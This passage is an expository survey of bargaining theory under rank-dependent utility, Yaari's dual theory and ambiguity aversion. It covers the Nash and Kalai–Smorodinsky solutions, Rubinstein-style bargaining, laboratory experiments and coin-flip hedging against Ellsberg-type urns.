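*The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*, by Köbberling and Peters, traces part of this ambiguity to the two sources of risk aversion in rank-dependent utility, concave utility and pessimistic probability weighting. Under a large class of solutions that satisfy a weak monotonicity condition, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a bargainer benefits from facing an opponent with more concave utility but does worse against one who weights probabilities more pessimistically.

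The choice between policies X and Y shows both effects. The table shows how the chance of X, the policy the first stakeholder prefers, depends on that stakeholder's attitude to risk. The second stakeholder maximises expected utility throughout. The second row replaces the first stakeholder's utilities with their square roots, which raises the utility of Y from 0.2 to 0.45.

| First stakeholder | Chance of X, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Chance of X, Nash |
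|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50% | 50% |
| Expected utility, more concave | 41% | 22% |
| w(p) = p² | 62% | 72% |
| Every chance short of certainty counts for half | 67% | 38% |

Concave utility raises the value of Y relative to X, so the first stakeholder needs a smaller chance of X to reach a given fraction of the best possible utility. Pessimistic weighting has the opposite effect, because it makes any chance of X less valuable to that stakeholder. According to a review of the paper, a pessimistic opponent "might insist on larger probabilities for good alternatives".

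The Nash solution follows no such rule for probability weighting. Both weighting functions in the table are pessimistic, yet one raises the first stakeholder's chance of X to 72 per cent and the other lowers it to 38 per cent. With w(p) = p², the weight rises faster than the probability once p is above a half, so extra chances of X are worth a lot to the first stakeholder. If every chance short of certainty is weighted at half its probability, an extra chance is worth only half as much as under expected utility, and the product is higher when the second stakeholder gets it. (A continuous function that climbs steeply just below certainty gives the same figures.) This irregularity is another reason Köbberling and Peters leave the Nash solution out of their axiomatic treatment.

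These results make it important to know why a party dislikes risk. A pessimist with w(p) = p² answers 45 per cent to Nash's question about Y. An arbitrator who assumes expected utility will read this as a utility of 0.45 and use the second row of the table when the third is correct. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives the pessimist a 41 per cent chance of X instead of 62 per cent.

The ordinal version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is designed to use those answers, so it also gives a pessimist less, as it did when two people with linear utility divided a dollar. A pessimist prefers almost any sure share to a gamble between everything and nothing.

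Köbberling and Peters also note that parties may misrepresent their preferences. Under the original Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first stakeholder would like to appear indifferent to consolation prizes and very pessimistic about gambles. An arbitrator who elicits utility and weighting separately must guard against exaggeration in both.

### Dividing money in Yaari's theory

Volij and Winter start from an awkward feature of the 1981 result. When two risk-averse people with expected utility divide a dollar, the Nash solution is a sure division, even if lotteries are available. Their attitudes to risk determine how much each gets, even though neither bears any risk under the agreement. Roth's explanation is that bargainers face a strategic risk, because neither knows what the other will do and the talks may fail. But Nash's model does not include the probabilities of failure.

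Two risk-lovers prefer to gamble for the whole dollar, and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. Each person's utility is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so the result is the same however much they love risk. Under expected utility, then, the strength of the bargainers' attitudes to risk affects the outcome when they are risk averse and agree on a safe split, but not when they love risk and agree on a lottery.

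Yaari's theory, in which all aversion to risk comes from the weighting function, reverses this. Volij and Winter let two people agree on any division of one unit of money or any lottery over divisions, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The feasible set is convex because the parties can average payments instead of probabilities. The draws of any two lotteries over divisions can each be listed so that the first person's payment rises from draw to draw while the second's falls. Each person's payments in the two lotteries then rise and fall together, so Yaari's theory values the draw-by-draw average of the lotteries at exactly the average of their values.

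Nash's axioms also keep their justification. Like expected utilities, Yaari's utilities are fixed only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so the axiom that units should not matter still makes sense. Volij and Winter note that this axiom requires more than its justification supports. Suppose two people divide 50 poker chips worth one cent each, and then the second person's chips become worth two cents each. The axiom requires the same division of chips, although nobody's scale of utility has changed. The same is true under expected utility if each chip is a 1 per cent chance of a dollar and the second person's chips become 2 per cent chances.

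If both people are risk-averse, each values a lottery at no more than its average payment. The two average payments add up to at most one, so for every lottery there is a sure division that is at least as good for both. The feasible set is the triangle below the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, and the Nash solution gives each person half. Making either person more or less risk-averse doesn't change this division, which seems reasonable when the agreement contains no risk.

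If both are risk-lovers, they have concave weighting functions. For any lottery over divisions, there is a winner-take-all lottery with the same average payments that both like at least as much. The Nash solution is then the chance p that maximises

w₁(p)·w₂(1 − p).

If the first person has w(p) = √p and the second is close to risk-neutral, with w(p) = p in the limit, the first wins with probability 1/3, by the same calculation as for the tariff. Volij and Winter proved in general that when a person becomes more risk-loving, their chance of winning does not rise and their opponent gains. The more risk-loving person gets more utility from any given lottery, so maximising the Nash product, which favours balanced gains, shifts some of the chance to the opponent.

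| | Two risk-averse people | Two risk-lovers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A sure division that gives less to the more risk-averse | A fair coin for everything, however risk-loving they are |
| Yaari's theory | An equal sure division, however risk-averse they are | A lottery for everything that gives a smaller chance to the more risk-loving |

In Yaari's theory, risk aversion is irrelevant only when the disagreement outcome is certain. Suppose instead that disagreement leads to a contest for the whole amount, which each side wins with probability one half. A pessimist with w(p) = p² values the contest at 0.25, and a risk-neutral opponent values it at 0.5. The Nash solution maximises (s − 0.25)(0.5 − s), where s is the pessimist's share, which gives s = 0.375. Under expected utility, someone with utility √s gets about 0.37 in the same situation. A dislike of risk therefore hurts under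 both theories, because disagreement leads to a gamble.

### Does negotiation reach these outcomes?

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, one party proposes an agreement, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. The parties settle at once because delay hurts them both, and each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept.

Bargaining models commonly make delay harmful in one of two ways. The parties may be impatient, so that waiting one period multiplies the value of an agreement by a discount factor δ below 1. Or they may not mind waiting, but the talks collapse with probability 1 − δ after each rejection. Under expected utility, an agreement x that is one period away is worth δ·u(x) in both cases, so the two games are strategically the same. As δ approaches 1, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Roth (1989), in *Risk Aversion and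 the Relationship between Nash's Solution and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, used this relationship to derive the effects of risk attitudes in both models in a unified way.

Greater risk aversion usually hurts a bargainer in this game, but not always, even under expected utility. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* solves the game with a constant discount rate for a family of utility functions that includes the common power and exponential forms. In some of these cases, greater risk aversion increases a bargainer's payoff, contrary to an earlier theorem by Roth.

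In Yaari's theory, the two games have different outcomes. Suppose a first party with w(p) = p² and a risk-neutral second party are dividing a dollar. If both are impatient with the same discount factor δ, waiting reduces the value of a sure share by the same fraction for each, and the weighting function does not affect the outcome. The party that proposes first keeps 1/(1 + δ) of the dollar. This share is close to half when δ is close to 1, which agrees with the Nash solution for Yaari's utilities.

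With a risk of breakdown, the first party values a share x that is one rejection away at δ²x, while the second values it at δx. The first party therefore behaves as if it were more impatient. If the risk is 1 per cent after each rejection and the first party makes the first proposal, its share is

(1 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99³) ≈ 0.337.

As the risk shrinks, this party's share approaches one third, which is also its share under the ordinal Nash solution. The same two people therefore divide the dollar equally if they are in a hurry, but unequally if they fear that the talks will collapse.

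Volij and Winter identify the ordinal rule that matches impatience, the dual ordinal Nash solution. It replaces the risk of breakdown with a shrinking prize. An agreement y stands if, for every alternative x and fraction α, whenever one party prefers a fraction α of x to the whole of y, the other finds the same fraction of y at least as good as the whole of x. Suppose the parties are splitting a dollar equally and one demands 60 cents. That party would accept any shrinkage that leaves more than 83 per cent of the 60 cents. The other would keep its 50 cents as long as at least 80 per cent of it is left, since the demand would give it only 40 cents, so it can hold out at any shrinkage the first party would accept. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so pessimism about them has no effect. A related rule by Dagan, Volij and Winter uses delay as the threat.

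Pessimism can thus hurt a bargainer more in some negotiations than in others. If delay only wastes time, a distorted view of probabilities need not weaken the parties when they divide money. If someone may walk out, what matters is marginal boldness, which Burgos, Grant and Kajii use to measure a party's willingness to risk disagreement for a small gain. Houba and colleagues point out that either more concave utility or a higher β can weaken a disappointment-averse party's position. Either change reduces the risk of disagreement that the party will accept.

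The breakdown game is easy to solve only for power weighting functions. With others, a party's plans may change between rounds. Suppose a party has linear utility and w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), and the talks have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing after each rejection. Before the first rejection, the party compares 75 cents in the second round with a dollar in the third. The probability of reaching the second round is 0.9, which has a weight of 0.68, so the 75 cents are worth 51 cents. The probability of reaching the third is 0.81, which has a weight of 0.56, so the dollar is worth 56 cents. The party therefore plans to hold out for the dollar. But once the second round arrives, the 75 cents are certain and the dollar is worth only 68 cents, so the party takes the 75 cents.

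An opponent who foresees this will offer less than the plan requires. Houba and colleagues explain that each round's proposals then depend on the next round's through equations with no general solution. They doubt that the link between alternating offers and the Nash solution extends to decision weights in general.

### Experiments on risk and bargaining

Laboratory experiments on this question began by removing differences in risk attitudes. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes a series of games in which two people bargain over how to divide 100 per cent of the lottery tickets, each hoping to win their own cash prize. Someone with 70 per cent of the tickets has a 70 per cent chance of winning their prize. Those who lose the draw or fail to agree get the same small amount, often nothing. Under expected utility, each person's utility is their percentage of the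 tickets, so Nash's theory predicts an equal division whatever the prizes are worth.

In a 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf, some bargainers knew only their own prize and others knew both. When they knew only their own, or when the prizes were equal, agreements clustered tightly around a 50 per cent chance for each person. When the prizes differed and both people knew it, agreements formed two clusters, one at equal chances and the other at chances that gave both people the same average winnings.

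Roth and Murnighan explored this further in 1982 with prizes of $20 and $5. The second cluster, in which the $20 player gets only 20 per cent of the tickets, appeared only if the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreement was most common, at 33 per cent, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and was unaware that the $20 player did not. The $5 player then could not tell whether the $20 player's disbelief was honest or a tactic.

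Roth argues that the known violations of expected utility almost all involve three or more outcomes and so cannot arise in these games. This is true of individual choices, since anyone prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. But some bargaining rules for non-expected utility still give different predictions. If the agreement maximised w₁(p)·w₂(1 − p), someone with w(p) = p² would get 67 per cent of the tickets against an expected-utility maximiser. The ordinal Nash solution gives 50 per cent if people multiply the probabilities of successive draws. The tight cluster at 50 per cent fits the ordinal rule better, but this is weak evidence because an equal division of tickets is also an obvious convention and nobody could observe an opponent's weighting function.

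Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985, published 1988) then tested the effects of risk aversion directly in the three studies of *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*. They first measured each participant's attitude to risk with choices such as $5 for sure or a lottery over $16 and $4. The more risk-averse participants then bargained over lottery tickets with the less risk-averse ones. Each pair played two games. In one, the disagreement payment was higher than the small prize, so an agreement could turn out worse than disagreement. In the other, it was lower. Nash's theory predicts that the more risk-averse person will do better in the game with the higher disagreement payment, as in the example with $16, $5 and $4 above.

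The results supported this prediction, but Murnighan and colleagues call the support modest. Risk aversion had smaller effects than some of those produced by focal points, the salient divisions around which the earlier agreements had clustered. The small stakes may be part of the reason. Someone with logarithmic utility for these amounts is indifferent between $5 and a lottery with a 16 per cent chance of $16 and an 84 per cent chance of $4. Nash's theory gives this person 54 per cent of the tickets in one game and 45 per cent in the other against a risk-neutral opponent, a difference of 9 percentage points. The two clusters in the experiment with $20 and $5 prizes were 30 points apart. Roth allows that the effect of risk aversion may grow with larger prizes.

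These studies do not show whether the bargainers' risk aversion came from their utility or from their weighting of probabilities. Volij and Winter add that the games had a strict deadline, after which each person got the disagreement payment. Rejecting an offer near the deadline carried a real risk of no agreement, so the game resembles alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, where expected utility and Yaari's theory both predict that risk aversion hurts the bargainer. A game in which delay shrinks the prize at a known rate would better distinguish the two theories.

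Other experiments raise doubts about whether people share risks as bargaining theory assumes. Suppose that two partners own a prospect that pays 100 or 40 with equal chances. If they split it equally, each gets 50 or 20. Suppose also that one partner is risk-averse, with utility √x, and the other is risk-neutral. Both would then be better off if the risk-averse partner took 34 for sure and the other took the remaining 66 or 6. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2000), in *A simple risk-sharing experiment*, tested whether pairs find such gains. An earlier experiment had suggested that people give them up so that both partners receive equal payments after the draw. The new experiment found that fairness was not a significant consideration. Instead, having to choose which prospect to share diverted the pairs from dividing it efficiently.

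Risk can also come from what happens if the parties fail to agree, rather than from the agreement itself. In an experiment by Clarke and Sopher (2017), described in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, participants divided their resources between production and preparing for a winner-take-all contest, which would take place if they failed to agree. Most invested too much in preparing for it. Yet many compromised even when fighting would have been more profitable, as one would expect of people who dislike an all-or-nothing gamble.

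People who see a poor settlement as a loss may react in the opposite way. Miettinen and colleagues (2019) point out that someone who feels disadvantaged by the terms on offer may be more willing to escalate a conflict when its outcome is riskier. A more uncertain contest strengthens such a person's threat to refuse, whereas it weakens the threat of someone who is risk-averse.

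## What changes when the probabilities are unknown?

A union and an employer may agree that next year's wages will depend on the state of the economy. They don't know the chance of a recession the way they know the chance that a coin lands heads. Many people dislike acting on unknown probabilities, a dislike economists call ambiguity aversion. It can affect bargaining differently from pessimism about known probabilities. For example, an ambiguity-averse party may welcome a coin flip as a hedge.

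### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known examples of ambiguity aversion in 1961. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, uses the one with two urns. The first urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet on a colour pays 1 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the first urn. No probabilities can explain these preferences, because they imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in the second urn, while the two probabilities must add up to one.

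*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* describes a version with a single urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair differs from the first only because both bets also win on yellow. As in the Allais choices, this shared addition should not matter, but it reverses the preference.

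### Two models of ambiguity aversion

In the maxmin model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a set C of probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s)·u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of option f in state s. Someone who thinks that the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent values a bet on either colour at 0.3. The same bet on the known urn is worth 0.5.

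Schmeidler's other model, Choquet expected utility, replaces probabilities with a capacity μ. A capacity gives weight 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain event, and it never gives an event less weight than any part of it. But the weights of red and black need not add up to one. If the outcomes, ranked from best to worst, are x₁, …, xₙ and occur in the events E₁, …, Eₙ, the value is

V = Σᵢ [μ(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) − μ(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁)]·u(xᵢ).

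This is the rank-dependent utility formula with weights for events instead of probabilities. With two outcomes it becomes μ(E)·u(better) + (1 − μ(E))·u(worse), where E is the event that gives the better outcome.

A capacity is convex if μ(E) + μ(F) ≤ μ(E ∪ F) + μ(E ∩ F) for all events E and F. With only two states, this means their weights add up to at most one. Schmeidler proved that a person with a convex capacity is also a maxmin decision-maker, whose set C contains every distribution that gives each event at least its weight. So a person who gives red and black a weight of 0.3 each makes the same choices as the person who considers chances of red from 30 to 70 per cent.

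In both models, people can still value lotteries with known probabilities by expected utility. Two such stakeholders each value a fair coin flip between policies X and Y at 0.6. If they let a ball from the unknown urn decide instead, and give each colour a weight of 0.3, the draw is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 to each, so both prefer the sure compromise Z, which is worth 0.5.

### Agreements that depend on the state of the world

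Driesen and colleagues study parties who divide one unit of a good and can agree on a different division for each state of the world. Each party has a concave utility function, which is 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole unit. The parties evaluate agreements by Choquet expected utility.

If the parties maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs, making the division depend on the state adds nothing to the feasible set. Every such agreement gives them a weighted average of the utility combinations from sure divisions, and the set of those combinations is already convex. If their beliefs differ, each party can take more in the states it considers likelier than the others do, which makes feasible some utility combinations that no sure division can give.

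Driesen and colleagues proved that the feasible set is convex whenever every party has a convex capacity. Averaging the payoffs of any two agreements in each state gives a third agreement. For each party, some probability distribution is worst under this averaged agreement. Under that distribution, the averaged agreement is worth at least the average of the other two, because the party's utility is concave. Each of those two is worth at least its own worst-case value. So every party values the averaged agreement at no less than the average of its two original values, and the parties can throw away any excess.

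The result can fail if the parties like ambiguity. In one example, two people with linear utility both give state 1 a weight of 0.9 and state 2 a weight of 0.5. If the first person gets everything in state 1 and the second gets everything in state 2, their utilities are (0.9, 0.5). The reverse agreement gives (0.5, 0.9). They can't reach the midpoint, (0.7, 0.7). Their highest equal utilities are 9/14 each, or about 0.64, which they get by giving the first person five sevenths of the unit in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The Nash product is 0.45 for each unequal agreement and 0.41 for the equal one, so the product rule produces a tie between the two unequal agreements, as it did for X and Y.

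A convex capacity is sufficient but not necessary for the feasible set to be convex. Suppose the first person gives state 1 a weight of 3/4 and state 2 a weight of 3/5, while the second gives state 1 a weight of 3/5 and state 2 a weight of 3/4. Both like ambiguity, but the feasible set is still convex, because each can take everything in the state they favour, which gives them utilities of (3/4, 3/4).

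### Who gains when one party becomes more ambiguity-averse?

Among parties with convex capacities, one party is more ambiguity-averse than another if it gives some events less weight and no event more. The more ambiguity-averse party considers a wider set of distributions, so it values uncertain agreements the same or less. The feasible set therefore shrinks or stays the same when a party becomes more ambiguity-averse. Greater risk aversion has the opposite effect, because it raises the utility of intermediate shares on the scale from 0 to 1.

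These changes have predictable effects under any monotonic solution, one that never makes a party worse off when the feasible set grows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is monotonic here because the most each party could get is always the whole unit, worth 1. Driesen and colleagues conclude that, under such solutions, a party's opponents do worse when it is more ambiguity averse and better when it is more risk averse. Köbberling and Peters had found the same contrast between pessimistic weighting and concave utility when the probabilities are known.

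If the capacities give every additional state some weight, a party that becomes more ambiguity-averse likes its new agreement at least as much as the old one, while a party that becomes more risk-averse gets an agreement it would not have preferred with its earlier tastes.

The Nash solution can reverse these effects. In a version of an example by Driesen and colleagues, two parties with linear utility divide one unit in each of three states. The first party assigns the states probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the second assigns them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the first party everything in state 3, the second everything in state 1, and each of them half in state 2, so each has a utility of 5/8.

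Now suppose the first party becomes unsure about state 2. It still gives state 3 a probability of 1/2, but thinks the probability of state 2 could be anything from 1/8 to 1/4, with state 1 making up the rest. A share in state 2 alone is now worth little to the first party, whereas equal shares in states 1 and 2 are free of ambiguity, because the two states together have a probability of 1/2. If the first party wants more than it can get from state 3, equal shares provide it with the smallest loss to the second party, but the second party still loses 1.5 units of utility for each unit the first gains this way.

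The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party everything in state 3 and one fifth of the unit in the other two states, which is worth 0.6 to each party, a small loss for the second. The Nash solution gives the second party everything in states 1 and 2, so the utilities become (1/2, 3/4). From there, raising the first party's utility by 1 per cent would lower the second's by about 1 per cent, so the product cannot rise. The second party gains from the first's ambiguity aversion. The first party would have preferred the old agreement, which it now values at 9/16.

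The table shows how the second party's utility changes in this example and in two others by Driesen and colleagues.

| Change in the first party | Second party, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Second party, Nash |
|---|---|---|
| More ambiguity-averse | 0.625 to 0.60 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| More risk-averse | 0.60 to 0.625 | 0.75 to 0.625 |
| Stops sharing the second party's beliefs | 0.60 to 0.625 | 0.75 to 0.625 |

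The example about risk aversion has two states. The first party gives each a probability of 1/2, while the second gives them 1/4 and 3/4. Under the Nash solution, the first party initially takes everything in state 1 and nothing in state 2. When its utility becomes more concave, a small share in state 2 becomes more valuable to it, and the Nash solution gives it a sixth of the unit there. This leaves the second party worse off, although both maximise expected utility. The 1981 result that greater risk aversion helps one's opponent does not apply, because it concerns agreements without risk.

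With linear utility and convex capacities that give every additional state some weight, the reversal caused by ambiguity aversion needs at least three states.

### Betting on different beliefs

The table's last row reflects a general result. If all parties maximise expected utility with the same beliefs, and one of them then changes its beliefs, the others do at least as well as before under any monotonic solution. Suppose that two people with linear utility both think that state 1 has a probability of 99 per cent. They split the unit equally, and each has an expected utility of 0.5. If the second comes to think that state 2 has a probability of 99 per cent, the first can take everything in state 1 and the second everything in state 2. Each then has an expected utility of 0.99. Driesen and colleagues describe this as one party exploiting the other's ignorance, but each person would think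 the other was the ignorant one. Each gain is calculated from that person's own beliefs, and the two sets of beliefs cannot both be right.

Ambiguity aversion can prevent such bets. If the parties have linear utility and their sets of probability distributions overlap, then for any agreement that depends on the state, some sure division is at least as good for both. Under a distribution in both sets, the parties' expected shares add up to at most one, and each party's worst-case value is no higher than its expected share. For example, suppose the first person considers chances of state 1 from 40 to 99 per cent, and the second considers chances from 1 to 60 per cent. Each then values the bet at 0.4, so both prefer an equal split.

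The parties may also disagree about which events are possible. Hanany and Gal, in *Asymmetric Nash bargaining with surprised players*, study events that affect whether the parties reach agreement but that only one party believes possible. Their "subjective Nash" solution adapts the ordinal Nash solution to parties with different beliefs. It requires an agreement to survive every appeal when each party judges the risk of disagreement by its own beliefs.

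### When failing to agree is the ambiguous outcome

In these examples, the parties are certain to get nothing if they fail to agree, so only the agreement can be ambiguous. Insurance reverses this, because a client without a policy faces a loss of unknown probability, and full cover protects the client from it.

Huang, Huang and Tzeng (2013), in *Insurance bargaining under ambiguity*, analyse a client who dislikes both risk and ambiguity and an insurer who is neutral to both. They use the smooth model of ambiguity, in which the client first calculates the expected utility EU(π) for each possible probability π of avoiding the loss, and then combines the results:

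Φ = φ⁻¹(average of φ(EU(π)) over the possible values of π).

The function φ is concave for someone who dislikes ambiguity. Unlike the maxmin model, this one separates how much ambiguity the client perceives from how much the client dislikes it. Huang and colleagues found that the Nash solution, with equal or unequal bargaining power, gives the client full cover. The premium rises if the client becomes more ambiguity-averse or if the possible probabilities spread further around the same average. They obtained the same results in a game of alternating offers.

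In a simplified case with the maxmin rule, a client may lose 100, with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and has linear utility for money. The insurer expects to pay out 20 on average. The client judges the uninsured position by its worst case, an expected loss of 30, and would pay up to that amount for cover. With equal bargaining power, the Nash solution maximises (P − 20)(30 − P), so the premium P is 25. If the range widens to between 0 and 40 per cent, the premium rises to 30.

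An ambiguity-averse party holds out for more when the outcome of agreement is ambiguous, at least under a monotonic solution, and concedes more when the outcome of disagreement is ambiguous. Risk aversion followed a similar pattern in Roth and Rothblum's games, where it could help a bargainer only if an agreement might turn out worse than no agreement.

Parties who jointly own an uncertain project can share its risk. *Stochastic Nash Bargaining* (2020) considers households that invest together in a solar plant and value payments by coherent risk measures. Such a measure values a payment at its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions, as the maxmin model does with linear utility. An extra euro paid for certain is therefore worth exactly one euro to every household. The households can use sure payments to share the gains from any decision, so they all want the plant run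 to create the most total value. The paper concludes that risk aversion makes cooperation easier, and that the best contracts divide the profit like a collection of standard options.

Experiments suggest that ambiguity can also prevent agreement. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) asked pairs to divide an asset whose value depended on a later draw from an Ellsberg urn. Partners who bargained freely failed to agree surprisingly often, which is unusual when the asset's value is certain or has known probabilities. An auction, in which both partners bid to buy the asset, was the most efficient of the three procedures tested, as theory predicted. An arbitrator may therefore do better by offering a fixed procedure than by leaving the parties to negotiate.

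### Measuring utility without known probabilities

A party's answer to Nash's question about chances of its best outcome depends on both its tastes for outcomes and its attitude to chance. Webb (2010), in *Agreeing to Spin the Subjective Roulette Wheel*, separates the two with bets on an event E that the parties agree on in advance. The parties need not know the event's probability or weight it the same way.

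Suppose that a party gives E the weight ρ, and we want the outcome z that lies halfway in utility between x and y, where x is better. Write xEy for a bet that pays x if E happens and y otherwise. We look for the z at which the party is indifferent between xEy and a second bet. If E happens, the second bet pays the sure equivalent of xEz, and otherwise it pays the sure equivalent of zEy. In utilities, the indifference is

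ρu(x) + (1 − ρ)u(y) = ρ[ρu(x) + (1 − ρ)u(z)] + (1 − ρ)[ρu(z) + (1 − ρ)u(y)].

After collecting terms and dividing by ρ(1 − ρ), we get u(x) + u(y) = 2u(z), which no longer contains the weight. For example, someone with utility √x and ρ = 0.3 names £25 as the midpoint between £100 and nothing. A bet that pays £100 if E happens and nothing otherwise is worth £9 to them. So is the second bet, which pays £42.25 if E happens and £2.25 otherwise.

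Repeating the procedure gives quarters, eighths and so on. Webb requires the agreement to give each party the same mixture of its best outcome and the disagreement outcome, and to be the best agreement that does so. These conditions lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When the person with utility √x divides £100 with someone whose utility is linear, the first gets £38 and the second £62, whatever weights they give to E. The method works for maxmin and Choquet preferences, among others, and the answer does not depend on which event the parties choose. Only tastes for outcomes affect the division, so ambiguity aversion does not change it. The ordinal version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, by contrast, gave a pessimist less. The published version, *Bargaining with subjective mixtures* (Webb, 2013), also characterises a version of the Nash solution.

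### Can a coin flip remove the ambiguity?

Suppose that a person knows nothing about the unknown urn and judges every bet by its worst case. A bet on red is worth 0, and so is a bet on black. In 1961 Howard Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin to choose the colour, which leads to these payments:

| | Red ball | Black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: bet on red | 1 | 0 |
| Tails: bet on black | 0 | 1 |

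If we read the table by columns, the person has a half chance of winning whichever ball comes out, so the worst case is 1/2 and the coin has removed the ambiguity. If we read it by rows, the person still faces an ambiguous bet after the coin lands. Each bet has a worst case of 0, so the average of the two worst cases is also 0, which is no better than betting without the coin.

An ambiguity-averse person who reads the table by columns strictly prefers a coin flip between two equally good bets to either bet alone. Pessimism about known probabilities never produces this preference.

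Raiffa used the coin to argue that people have no reason to prefer the known urn. Saito objects that this argument assumes the reading by columns, when the reading by rows is equally natural, especially if the toss comes before the draw. Saito's model weights the column value by δ and the row value by 1 − δ, where δ is the degree to which the person believes that randomising removes the ambiguity. The flip is then worth δ/2, so a person with δ = 0.5 would exchange it for a sure utility of 0.3, but one with δ = 0.8 would not. Saito adds that people can use Raiffa's method only if they are free to choose the colour and stick to the result of the toss.

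Much of the theoretical debate concerns how to represent the coin. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, compared two standard frameworks. In Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, each state of the world leads to a lottery with known probabilities, so the coin toss is part of the outcome, and people may strictly prefer to randomise. In a framework like Leonard Savage's, heads and tails are part of the description of the state, and people are indifferent to randomising unless they prefer one device to another with the same probabilities. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, later showed that people who stick to their plans must be indifferent to randomising before the uncertainty resolves, but may still like some randomising afterwards.

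Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, develop a theory in which the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn. It leads to stronger ambiguity aversion than Schmeidler's model, because a person faces the ambiguity again after each result of the toss. It also explains why someone might dislike using an urn to choose between two unambiguous bets. Suppose one bet wins on heads, the other wins on tails, and the colour of the ball decides which bet counts. If the ball is drawn first, the person has a half chance of winning whatever its colour, but if the coin is tossed first, winning depends on a ball of unknown colour. Monet and Vergopoulos consider both timings plausible and say that the right choice depends on the application.

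*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) uses a single set of axioms to cover randomising both before and after the ambiguity resolves. People like randomising afterwards, because it evens out their payoffs across states. They dislike randomising beforehand, because it provides no hedge and makes their payoffs depend on more uncertain events. Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) allows a partial hedge. In its model, nature chooses a set of possible probability distributions before the person acts and picks one from that set afterwards. Randomising can protect against the first choice but not the second.

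These distinctions matter when stakeholders choose between X and Y by drawing from the unknown urn. With a weight of 0.3 on each colour, the draw was worth 0.44 to each stakeholder. Suppose a fair coin now decides which colour stands for X. If the stakeholders value this procedure colour by colour, each has a half chance of X and a half chance of Y whichever colour is drawn, which is worth 0.6. If they value it separately for heads and tails, it is still worth 0.44.

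The reading by rows is the one that helps people who like ambiguity. Suppose the two people with weights of 0.9 and 0.5 toss a coin to choose between their lopsided agreements. Under this reading, they average the values of the two agreements and each gets 0.7, which fills the gap in their feasible set. If they instead value the toss state by state, each has a half chance of the whole unit in every state, which is worth only 0.5.

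### Experiments on randomising

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested which view people take. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity. When participants chose a colour and then made a single choice between the bags, 50 per cent chose the known bag.

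Other participants chose a bag for each colour, knowing that only one of their two choices, selected at random, would count. Choosing the unknown bag both times guaranteed a half chance of €10.20 whichever chip came out, as in Raiffa's argument. Only 28.7 per cent chose the known bag both times when the random selection came before the chips were drawn, and 25.3 per cent when it came afterwards. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants hedged, while the rest treated each choice in isolation.

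The difference between 28.7 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant. If participants had read the table by rows when the random selection came first, the hedge would have disappeared and about half of them would again have chosen the known bag. The people who hedged seem to have ignored the order of events.

A follow-up experiment with 215 participants tested the idea, based on the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, that randomising should provide no hedge if the experimenter fills the unknown bag afterwards. Random selection still reduced the share of people who chose the known bag by 11 percentage points, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic ended data collection early. The experiment also found no sign that people hedge by tossing an imaginary coin when they make a single choice. Filling the bag after that choice should have made such a hedge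 useless, but it did not noticeably change behaviour.

People may also avoid or accept ambiguous bets because they misunderstand them. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that participants did not fully understand the decision they faced, so their choices did not reflect their preferences alone. When the experimenters explained the decision more clearly, participants' choices moved towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility with personal probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is therefore not just a mistake that disappears with explanation. An arbitrator who offers a coin flip as a hedge should explain how it works before asking the parties what it is worth to them.

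## Should the group's own choice obey expected utility?

A coin flip can hedge against an urn with unknown contents, but the Nash solution can also select a coin flip when all probabilities are known and every party obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. When both stakeholders maximise expected utility, policies X and Y each have a Nash product of 0.2, while a fair coin flip between them has a Nash product of 0.36. A group that ranks lotteries by their Nash product therefore strictly prefers the coin flip to either policy.

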